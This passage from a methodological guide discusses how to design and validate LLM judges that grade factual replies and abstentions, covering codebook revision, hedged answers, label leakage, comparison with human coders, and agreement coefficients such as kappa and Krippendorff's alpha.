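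- False refusals, which invent a reason for not answering. Asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, a model replied that there were no clear records. (It was the soprano Sumi Jo.)
- Irrelevant answers, such as naming a painter, and the wrong one, when the question asked for a painter's courtesy name.
- Broken text, in which the reply collapses into gibberish.

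All three now count as incorrect. Ko and colleagues report that agreement with human experts on "not attempted" versus "incorrect" rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. That is a large gain from a few added lines, but they checked it only on the replies of one model, HCX SEED 14B in its reasoning mode, and on one boundary between two grades. They don't give the number of replies. If both prompts were tested on the same ones, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 372, with disagreements falling from 92 to 9. They also don't mention testing on a separate set of replies that weren't used to write the counter-examples.

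The 97.58% agreement also can't show whether the judge still recognises an honest "I don't know". In the main results, the revised judge graded 64.4% of this model's replies incorrect and 1.6% not attempted. If the experts' codes had a similar mix, a judge that called all of these replies incorrect would have agreed with them about 97.6% of the time without recognising a single abstention. The counter-examples probably did help, though, since they address errors that the researchers had seen in actual replies.

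The revision also created new conflicts. Under one added rule, replies that express uncertainty but still attempt an answer "must be graded as INCORRECT rather than NOT_ATTEMPTED". Read literally, the rule covers hedged replies that get the answer right, but the prompt's examples of correct replies still include a hedged one that names both Malia and Sasha. The rule's author surely meant it only for replies that aren't correct. Another added rule reserves "not attempted" for replies that offer no guess or partial explanation, but the prompt's examples of that grade still include a reply that gives only Malia's name. Telling the judge to check whether a reply is correct before choosing between the other grades would settle the first conflict. Settling the second requires deciding which grade the Malia reply should get, then changing either the rule or the example to match.

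(SimpleQA's old conflict over a height of 1.73 metres has gone. The prompt that Ko and colleagues print gives a range of 1.72 to 1.74 and uses "1.74" as the example.)

Readers should be careful about comparing "not attempted" rates across these tests. Llama 3.1 70B left 65.3% of the original SimpleQA unattempted under the original prompt, but 0.2% of KoSimpleQA. Much of this difference seems to come from the language of the questions rather than the stricter codebook, because the rate rose to 40.5% when the researchers translated the Korean questions into English.

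### A code for the judge's own doubt

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, adapted SimpleQA's scheme for 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. They added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't tell whether the reply matches the reference answer. A codebook should keep this grade separate from "not attempted", which describes what the model did, because combining them would make the model seem to decline more questions than it did.

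Cheng and colleagues say that the extra grade, "unknown", made an already accurate judge more accurate, but they don't say by how much. It can't have affected many replies, because the published shares of correct and unattempted replies, together with the accuracy on attempted questions, leave less than 1% for "unknown". They also have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each reply three times and average the results, so a reply with two "correct" grades and one "incorrect" counts as two-thirds correct. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but not consistent mistakes. A panel of three different models ranked the tested systems in the same order, which is better evidence of reliability, though only for the ranking and not for individual grades.

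A code of this kind needs watching because a judge can overuse it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that assess both images and text, let judges answer "N/A" when they could not evaluate a response. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so on nearly half of one type of deliberately altered item. The paper leaves items marked "N/A" out of the scores and reports their share separately. This seems the right practice, because a judge's score on the items it found easy to grade is weak evidence of its performance on the rest.

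### One hedged reply, several codes

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1913, and a model replies, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912." This reply is incorrect under SimpleQA's rules, because a hedge doesn't excuse a contradiction. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain from questions they can't properly answer, counts the same reply as an abstention. Its judge prompt gives "I am not sure" as an example of abstention, and treats a direct answer as a non-abstention only if it lacks sufficient caveats or uncertainty.

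The table compares this reply with a second invented one. The codes come from applying each set of rules as written, which a real judge might not do.

| Rules | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" | "It was 1912 or 1913, I'm not sure which" |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| KoSimpleQA, Ko and colleagues | Incorrect | Not attempted by its example, incorrect by its rule |
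| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Incorrect | Probably correct |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect or not attempted | Incorrect or not attempted |
| *AbstentionBench* | Abstention | Abstention |

The "probably correct" verdict comes from a rule that accepts any reply that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer, and a reply that names both years arguably covers the right one. In *Cortex*, the accompanying description places uncertainty under "not attempted", but the prompt mentions only replies that admit to not knowing, refuse, or are too vague. The result also depends on an earlier step, which extracts an answer from the reply and passes it to that judge. If the extraction keeps only "1912", the judge never receives the hedge.

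These differences give developers different incentives. A model trained to begin every reply with "I'm not sure, but" would give no better or worse answers, and its SimpleQA grades should stay the same. Under the rules of *AbstentionBench*, however, it would seem to abstain nearly all the time.

A middle category is one solution. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses "partial abstention" for replies that include a statement that the model can't answer, followed by a conjectured answer. The people who checked the *AbstentionBench* judge had codes for full, partial and no abstention, but the judge could return only yes or no, so partial cases had to be counted as one or the other.

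Recording the answer and the hedge as separate codes is usually better, because a researcher can then apply any of these rules later. The answer is also easier to code. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* notes that different readers take the same hedging expression to mean different probabilities, so coders will disagree about whether "I think" is a sufficient caveat, but they should disagree less about whether the reply settles on 1912.

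### What the judge should not see

A coder should not know which code the researcher expects. The judge prompt in *AbstentionBench* breaks this rule. It contains the question, the reply and a "ground truth abstention label" for whether a model should abstain from answering that question. The prompt also includes a warning that the label may be noisy and an instruction to rely mainly on other information. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a later study of when reasoning models abstain, reuses the prompt, including the label.

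The test compares whether a model should abstain with whether it did. If the judge relies on the label for whether a question is answerable, it will tend to code a vague reply as an abstention when the question has no answer, and as an answer when the question has one. Both errors make the tested model look better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Some of the agreement between the judge and the label would then come from the judge's use of the label.

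A blank reference-answer field can reveal the label even after the label is deleted, because *AbstentionBench* supplies reference answers only for questions that a model should answer. A judge that codes only abstention rarely needs the reference answer, so the safest course is to leave out both the label and the reference answer. A judge of correctness needs the reference answer, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply or any hint of which result the researchers hope for.

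A researcher can test how much such information matters. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attaches irrelevant labels to responses, such as "expert" or "human", and checks whether the verdicts change. A similar test for abstention could give the judge the same replies with the true label, the opposite label and no label. The effect may be small. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, tells its judge the task category and found that this changed about three of 200 outcomes (1.5%). A task category is a weaker hint than the expected answer, though, and leaving the label out has no downside.

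### From pilot to frozen codebook

Nobody writes a good codebook at the first attempt. Chew and colleagues have the model code a sample of texts with the draft, review its codes and its stated reasons, and revise. Only then do people and the model code a new sample to measure agreement. For a judge of model replies, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Draft the entries and code a pilot sample, with at least two people and the judge working separately.
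2. Sort every disagreement by its cause: an unclear rule, a hard case or a coder error.
3. Revise the rules.
4. Test the revised codebook on fresh replies.
5. Freeze it, and use only the frozen version for the results.

Step 2 takes the most judgement. If a rule permits both codes, as KoSimpleQA's rules do for the Malia reply, it is unclear and needs rewriting. In a hard case, the rule is clear enough but the reply is ambiguous. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model was asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department. It gave no number, which looks like declining, but it also said that the show never states one, which contradicts the reference answer of seven. Researchers can decide such a case and add it to the codebook as a borderline example, or accept that some replies will always divide coders. A coder error is a departure from a clear rule,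 such as marking "Sasha and Malia" incorrect because the names are in the wrong order. Coder errors are usually not a reason to change the codebook, but if errors of one kind recur, the judge may need a simpler prompt or a better model.

When a model judge's code looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the judge made an error or the rule is unclear. Asking for a reason with each code helps, but Chew and colleagues warn that the stated reason may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Comparing the judge with two people who code only from the written rules is more informative. If the two people agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge has probably made an error. If they also disagree with each other, the rule needs revising. Chew and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model's codes for a yes-or-no category split about evenly, since a model that doesn't understand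 the category may guess. A category that applies to half the texts produces the same split, so an even split suggests guessing but doesn't prove it.

Testing a judge on fresh replies matters because its prompt can already contain the answers for the old ones. In an invented example, a judge disagrees with people on 20 of 100 pilot replies, and the researcher adds all 20 to the prompt as examples with the right codes. The judge now matches people on 99 of the 100 pilot replies, but on only 84 of 100 new ones. Because the pilot result mostly measures the judge's ability to copy from its prompt, only the result on new replies is evidence of how well it will code the thousands that remain.

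*AbstentionBench* handled this well. Its researchers coded 300 replies by hand, used half of them to choose and adjust the judge, and kept the other half for the final figures. They also tried adding examples for each type of question to the prompt, but found no improvement. *AgentAbstain* reports several changes to its rubric during validation, including a new rule that counts an agent as abstaining if it blocks the problematic step but completes the safe ones. The rule is sensible, and the judge had been missing such cases. But if the final agreement figure comes from the same replies that prompted the changes, it is too high. Researchers who look at the errors in a test set and then revise again have turned it into a second pilot sample, and they need new replies for the test.

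Freezing covers the model version, settings and script as well as the prompt. Researchers can still fix a bad rule after freezing, but this creates a new codebook, and they have to code the earlier replies again before comparing old scores with new ones.

### How much revision helps

Some evidence suggests that models code better from better instructions. Chew and colleagues cite an early study in which prompts built from a codebook did better than prompts built from examples, although both did worse than expert coders. The most detailed test is in *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025). Most collections of human ratings don't include the reasons for them, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried to infer the reasons with a model.

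The researchers gave a reasoning model the original codebook and a text, had it reason to a rating 16 times, and kept the first attempt that matched the human rating. A model then used the kept reasoning to write step-by-step instructions and a more detailed description of each point on the scale. Four other models rated held-out texts with the original codebook and with the new one. The researchers measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over eight rating tasks, tau rose from 0.316 with the original codebook to 0.361 with the new one. It reached only 0.341 when a different model supplied the reasoning.

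The improvement is real but modest, and it was smaller on the tasks most like grading honesty. Tau rose from 0.354 to 0.370 for the correctness of chatbot replies, and from 0.166 to 0.188 for the consistency of news summaries with their articles. Zhang and colleagues dropped texts whose human ratings differed widely, so the test left out many of the cases where a codebook has the most disagreement to resolve. The method also assumes that reasoning which leads to the human rating resembles the human's reasoning, but a model can reach the right rating for a bad reason.

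Agreement among the four models also rose, from an average of 0.580 to 0.621, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it fell from 0.883 to 0.810 when they rated how engaging short stories were, even though their agreement with people on that task rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the vague original codebook had let the models rely on a shared bias.

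## Choosing whom to compare the judge with

Once the codebook is frozen, researchers can compare the judge's codes with those from a second run of the same judge, from another model, or from people. Repeated runs cost almost nothing and people cost the most, but a repeated run won't reveal errors the judge makes consistently, and another model won't reveal errors it shares with the judge.

### The same judge, run again

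Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models as judges three times each, with the same prompt and settings. On the SummaC test, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, which resembles checking a reply against a reference answer. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For SummaC, they also measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity against human labels.

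| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most stable of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. Stability also depended on the property being rated. When scoring summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly stable on coherence and factual consistency but very unstable on fluency. The study covers no proprietary models and nothing from 2026, so its figures are a reason to test one's own judge, not an estimate of how a current one would perform.

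Instability limits how accurate a single run can be. Suppose there are two possible grades and two runs agree on 80% of replies. If the judge gives its more usual grade with probability *p* for each reply, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.8 when *p* is about 0.89. A single run could then match the correct labels on at most about 89% of replies, on average, whatever those labels are. If the instability is concentrated in a few replies, the limit is lower.

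Switching off random sampling makes the judge give the same output every time, but it hides information. A reply whose grade would vary between runs with sampling on now gets a single grade, and nobody can tell it from a clear case. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that switching off sampling hurts performance, but this is a weaker objection, because the losses in their table are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than one standard deviation between ordinary runs.

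Taking the majority of several runs improved all three judges by only 1.2 to 2.5 points. The gain may be small because a judge tends to repeat its errors from run to run. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes from one judge, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of replies, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

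Their model of a jury gives every item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the judge's accuracy, ρ is the error correlation and *s* = 1/ρ − 1. For a hypothetical judge that is right 80% of the time, five independent votes would produce a correct majority 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.68 the figure is about 81%, and with 0.95 it is 80%, the same as for a single vote. On LLMBar, the model's predictions were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the juries' real accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points.

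The smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, shows how little stability can mean. It was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and three and five votes raised this only to 47.5% and 48.2%. Someone who checked only its repeated runs would have found it very consistent. (It is a poor example of what shared errors cost a jury, though, because with accuracy below 50% independent votes would have made the majority worse.)

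### Other models

A jury of different models would do better if the models made different mistakes. Yang and colleagues also tried such juries, and they too did worse than we would expect if their errors were independent, although the paper gives no figures for the shortfall. All the models had received the same prompt, and an unclear rule can mislead every model that reads it. Models also learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some misconceptions.

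Shared errors make agreement between models hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each grade 90% of replies correctly and that there are only two possible grades. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of replies (both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%). If they make the same errors, they agree on 100% and look far more reliable, even though their accuracy is still 90%.

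*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) compared its judges with each other and with people. The study sent 16 models blunt and disguised requests for help with research misconduct, along with harmless requests about the same situations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then coded each reply as refusing or complying. The two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 replies (kappa 0.942). Three people independently coded a stratified sample of 1,000 replies. Kappa against their consensus was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude, compared with 0.878 among the three people.

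The judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another, which is good evidence that the judges are reliable on this task. But they agreed with each other more closely than with people, so reporting only the 0.942 agreement between judges would have made them look better than the human check did. Because the samples differ, the gap only roughly measures what the two judges share. Refusal is easier to recognise than a false claim or a half-hearted admission of ignorance, and the same judges might do worse on those.

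Comparing judges is better for finding problems than for ruling them out. If each reply has one correct code, at least one judge is wrong wherever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The two SciIntBench judges disagreed on 3.7% of replies, so their average error rate is at least about 1.9%. The comparison can also reveal favouritism. Meguimtsop and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.5 judged OpenAI's models more favourably than Claude did, and found that it credited them with refusing more often, by 0.98 percentage points.

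Disagreement between models also helps to decide which replies people should read. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had 13 models and three people code texts from 14 political science studies. Its measure of disagreement among the models runs from 0, when all give the same code, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the half of the studies with better human agreement, this measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. People should also read some of the uncontested replies, because those include any errors that every model makes.

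### People

Only a comparison with people can catch errors that models share. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Draw replies from the actual run, and remove the judge's grades and the names of the models that wrote them.
2. Have at least two people, neither of whom wrote the codebook, code every reply separately. Three are better, because they can form a majority and some of the tests described below need them.
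3. Compute the agreement between the people before they discuss anything.
4. Have someone else settle the disagreements from the codebook, without knowing who gave which code. Keep the original codes.
5. Compare the judge with each person as well as with the settled codes.

Step 5 shows whether the judge agrees with a human coder less than human coders agree with each other. The judge's agreement with the settled codes can't show this on its own, because each human coder would also score below 100% against them.

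The choice of people matters as much as their number. Haldar and Hockenmaier examined existing ratings that experts and online crowdworkers had given to summaries. The crowdworkers agreed moderately with one another, with an alpha of 0.48 to 0.51 on each of four properties, but their agreement with the experts did not exceed 0.247 on any property. A judge could therefore agree well with one group and poorly with the other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowdworkers agreed with the study's three doctoral students less well than recent models did, so cheap human labels may be a worse standard than the judge itself.

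### How many replies to code

In their guidelines for content analysis, Lombard and colleagues recommend a reliability sample of at least 50 units or 10% of the total, and say it will rarely need to exceed 300. Ten percent is 100 replies for the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 433 for the original SimpleQA, which is already more than 300.

The maximum makes more statistical sense than the percentage, because precision depends mainly on how many replies people code and hardly at all on what share of a large run that is. If the judge agrees with a person on 90% of a random sample, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 8 points with 50 replies, 3 with 300 and 2 with 1,000. Going from 50 to 300 is well worth the effort, but going on to 1,000 usually isn't, unless the extra replies are needed to cover particular models or categories.

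A larger sample is usually needed because some categories are rare. The revised KoSimpleQA judge graded 1.6% of one model's replies "not attempted", so a random sample of 300 of that model's replies would contain about five. If a judge missed two of the five, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, but it could easily have missed one or three, which would make the estimate 80% or 40%. Krippendorff recommends stratified sampling in such cases, in which the researcher divides the texts into groups and draws enough from each to test every category.

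The easiest way to form the groups is by the judge's own grades, for example 100 replies that it graded "not attempted" and 200 others. This gives a good estimate of how many of its "not attempted" grades are right, but is much worse at finding the abstentions that the judge missed, which are scattered among thousands of other replies. It helps to add a third group of replies that the judge graded as attempts but that contain phrases such as "I'm not sure" or that a second model coded differently. With any grouping, the researcher has to weight the results by each group's share of the full run before estimating overall agreement or sensitivity.

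### When the people miss the errors

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found human labels so incomplete that they made a useful judge look worthless. They collected 541 chatbot replies to medical questions and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked the sections where they found factual errors. The readers agreed unanimously on 77% of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had been read by at least two people, but they all found an error in only six sections.

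A GPT-5 judge then flagged 389 sections in which no reader had found an error. These 389 became part of a pool of 834 for adjudication, together with 402 sections on which the readers had disagreed, 35 in which a deliberately planted error had apparently escaped everyone, and eight in which only the readers had found an error. Medical experts and fact-checkers ruled on the whole pool separately:

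| Adjudicators | Error | No error | Adjudicators split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 692 | 120 | 22 |
| Fact-checkers | 596 | 172 | 66 |

Cecil and Freedman don't report the rulings on the 389 sections separately, but their other totals set a minimum for agreement with the judge. The judge flagged 592 sections in the pool, and the medical experts agreed with it on about 530 of these and the fact-checkers on about 514. Even if all the disagreements were among the 389, the experts must have agreed with the judge on at least 80% of those sections, and the fact-checkers on at least 70%.

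The judge's precision, the share of its flags that counted as correct, was 2% when measured against the sections on which all the first readers agreed, and 90% after adjudication. It still missed 29% of the errors in the reference set that included the medical experts' rulings. Readers had caught some of the errors it missed, so the judge could not have replaced the readers.

The 90% is probably too high. The adjudicators saw the judge's and readers' comments, though not who had written them. The medical experts found errors in 65% of cases before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. Some comments must have pointed out real errors, but persuasive wrong comments would also have raised the figure. When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05, because nearly all their rulings were "error" and chance alone would produce most of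 that agreement. The reference set also favours the judge that helped to build it. In nine fresh runs of the same judge, median precision was 82%, partly because nobody had adjudicated the new sections that those runs flagged.

Short factual questions with a reference answer are easier to check than a page of medical advice, so people who grade SimpleQA replies probably miss much less. For longer replies, researchers should expect some of the judge's apparent false alarms to be correct. They can mix these cases with a random sample of replies on which everyone agreed and have someone adjudicate them all, hiding any comments until the adjudicator has given a first verdict.

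### When the people disagree with one another

Content analysts commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 as good and one of 0.667 as the lowest that supports even tentative conclusions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students coded 100 texts from each of the 14 studies. Alpha ranged from 0.869 for negative campaigning to −0.022 for emotive rhetoric, where agreement was slightly below chance. It was under 0.667 in 11 studies, and only one reached 0.8.

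Trained coders would probably have done better. The students were the paper's own authors, but by design they did no practice coding and did not discuss difficult cases. They had also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles. Rare categories also lowered alpha, which was 0.372 for one concept even though the coders agreed 90% of the time. When the researchers rewrote a vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

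The models agreed more with people in the studies where people agreed more with one another. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the students had an average alpha of 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models between 0.29 and 0.44. An alpha of 0.4 between a judge and a person is therefore hard to interpret without the alpha between two people. The paper also argues that human codes should not automatically take precedence when models disagree with them. That is reasonable where careful people also disagree with one another, but less so where they agree.

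### Replies with more than one defensible code

Coders sometimes disagree because more than one rating of an item could be correct. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call such items indeterminate. The usual procedure forces each coder to choose one rating, and the choice may reflect habit more than judgement. Guerdan and colleagues found that the judges that look best under forced choice can be among the worst when validation allows for several correct ratings, because people and judges resolve the ambiguity differently.

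An invented example shows how the ranking of two judges can reverse when human coders may choose more than one code. Of 100 replies, 50 are clear and 50 could reasonably be coded either "incorrect" or "not attempted". Forced to choose one code, the coders call all 50 unclear replies "not attempted". Judge A does the same but gets ten of the clear replies wrong. Judge B calls the unclear replies "incorrect" and gets every clear one right. Under forced choice, A agrees with the coders on 90% of replies and B on 50%. If the coders may mark every code they find defensible, A still scores 90%, but B scores 100%.

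Letting coders mark more than one code is therefore worth doing, at least for part of the sample. But it doesn't settle which score to publish, since judges A and B would report very different abstention rates. If the codebook can't be made clearer, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests calculating the result twice, first with all the ambiguous texts coded one way and then with all of them coded the other. For the 100 replies in the example, the two abstention rates would be 50 percentage points apart, which shows readers that the rule needs more work.

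### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that a judge codes as well as a person. With few replies, it will often show no significant difference even if the judge is much worse. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead assumes that the judge differs from a person by more than a set margin, and accepts the judge only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a small sample makes the judge less likely to pass.

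In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each member of a group of human coders in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated alpha. They took the margin from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people. The model passed on film ratings (*p* = 0.004) but failed on the truthfulness of political statements (*p* = 0.155), the task closer to grading honesty. The second result is weak evidence about the model, however, because the people's own alpha on truthfulness was 0.098, and replacing a person with random labels lowered it only to 0.090. Replacing one of 43 people can't change alpha much, and there was little agreement to lose.

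Equivalence is also an odd requirement for a judge, because one that codes more reliably than a typical person can fail it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test only whether the judge is worse than a person by more than the margin. Their procedure needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the person set aside does.
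2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well, and the share on which the person does at least as well. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin can decide the result. In an invented comparison on 100 replies, the judge and one person tie on 80, the judge is closer to the other coders on 8, and the person is closer on 12. The judge therefore does at least as well as the person on 88% of replies, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With a margin of 0.2 the judge wins (*t* = −3.6), but with a margin of 0.1 it doesn't (*t* = −1.3). Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers,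 because experts cost more. As a result, the judge gets the most leeway where the human codes are probably best. That may suit a researcher on a budget, but one who mainly wants a correct honesty score would do better to base the margin on how much error is acceptable in the score.

At least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. When the models rated summaries with no examples in the prompt, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on factual consistency, the property closest to honesty.

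The test has two weaknesses for grading honesty. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by their measure, always gives the majority's code. A judge that finds errors the people missed will therefore lose to them, as the GPT-5 judge would have against the first readers of the medical replies. A judge can also pass while missing every case of a rare category. Suppose that three people agree on all of 100 replies, five of which are abstentions, and that the judge codes the other 95 correctly but misses every abstention. It ties with each person on 95 replies and loses on five, which is close enough to pass even with a margin of 0.1. The paper's appendix gives a modification for unbalanced labels, which researchers who measure abstention should use.

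*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that would reject that judge. It doesn't require the same people to code every item, which is useful when many coders each read a few replies. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human codes for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's code, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if the researcher can be confident that alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus the people's alpha. If the people's alpha is 0.8, the permitted fall is 0.02, and if it is 0.3, the permitted fall is 0.07. When people agree perfectly, as in the earlier example, no fall is permitted.

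About 100 items were often enough. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model could use the best of its four or five prompts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because several attempts on the same items give a judge more chances to pass by luck. One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

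A pass still means only that the judge is about as good as one more person from the same group. In simulations, judges that coded at random began to pass when the human coders' alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where it is at least 0.2. That minimum guards against meaningless results, but it is far below the 0.667 that content analysts require for tentative conclusions. If the human coders' alpha is 0.3 when they code whether replies are honest, a judge that passes has matched people whose codes would be too unreliable to publish.

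## Computing and reading agreement coefficients

How much 90% agreement means depends on how common abstentions are. If half the replies are abstentions, a judge has to be good at telling them from other replies to reach 90%, but if only 5% are, a judge that never recognises an abstention can reach 95%. Coefficients such as kappa and alpha adjust raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance, but statisticians define chance in different ways, and the same set of codes can score 0.28 under one definition and 0.88 under another.

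### Observed and expected agreement

Raw agreement, also called percent agreement, is the share of replies that two coders code the same way. Hayes and Krippendorff object that only the top of its scale has a clear meaning. Independent coders almost never disagree about everything, so 0% isn't a realistic floor, and nobody can say how far 70% is above the real floor. Agreement also gets harder as a codebook adds categories, which gives a judge with two grades an advantage over one with three.

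Most coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a real example from a task close to grading honesty. A person regraded 784 items that a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, had already graded, and the two agreed on 682 of them, or 87.0%. Given how often each of them used each grade, they would agree on 40.9% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.870 − 0.409)/(1 − 0.409), or 0.78.

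The coefficients differ in how they define *e*. For a yes-or-no code, let *h* be the share of replies that the human codes "yes", *j* the judge's share, and *m* the average of the two.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | *m*² + (1 − *m*)² | Chance means drawing both codes at random from one shared distribution |
| Cohen's kappa | *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*) | Chance means drawing each code at random from that coder's own distribution |
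| Gwet's AC1 | 2*m*(1 − *m*) | Only some codes are guesses, and there are fewer guesses when one category dominates |

With more categories, pi adds up the squared average shares, and kappa adds up the products of the two coders' shares. AC1 adds up *m*(1 − *m*) over the categories and divides the sum by the number of categories minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5.

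Readers can also run the formula backwards to find the expected agreement behind a published result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses of judges, mentions a dataset with 0.80 raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, and explains the gap by the dominance of one category. These figures imply an expected agreement of about 0.51, which is what two equally common categories would give, so the gap doesn't require a dominant category. (The review's median raw agreement is 0.83 and its median kappa is 0.78, but they come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them isn't the typical size of the correction.)

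Pi and kappa are nearly equal when the two coders use each category at similar rates. When the rates differ, kappa is higher than pi. Suppose a person and a judge code 200 replies, agree on 80 abstentions and 80 answers, and disagree on 40. If the disagreements are split equally in both directions, pi and kappa are both 0.60. If the judge codes all 40 as abstentions and the person codes them all as answers, pi stays at 0.60 but kappa rises to 0.62. The increase is small, but a consistent bias should not make a judge look more reliable. This is one of Hayes and Krippendorff's main reasons for rejecting kappa as a measure of reliability.

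In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) bases AC1 on the assumption that coders usually know the right code and guess only when they don't. Agreement by chance then requires at least one coder to be guessing. With two categories, a guess leads to agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 1 when the codes are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Chance agreement is half of that, or 2*m*(1 − *m*).

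The approximation is the weak point because it treats an even split as a sign of guessing, although the replies themselves may be evenly split. It also assumes that guessing coders choose each category equally often, which Gwet concedes may not always be true. A coder who knows that abstentions are rare will probably guess "not abstained", which makes the codes more lopsided.

### Krippendorff's alpha

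Alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, code ten items as 0 or 1 and disagree on four. Together they assign 20 codes, 14 of them zeros and six of them ones. Two of these codes drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19), or 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.10. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, but this is barely better than chance.

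For two coders and unordered categories, alpha is nearly the same as pi, and the difference disappears in large samples. Alpha also works with any number of coders, with missing codes and with ordered categories. It compares only the codes each item received, so an item with three codes still counts and an item with one code drops out. For ordered categories, it gives more weight to disagreements between codes that are further apart.

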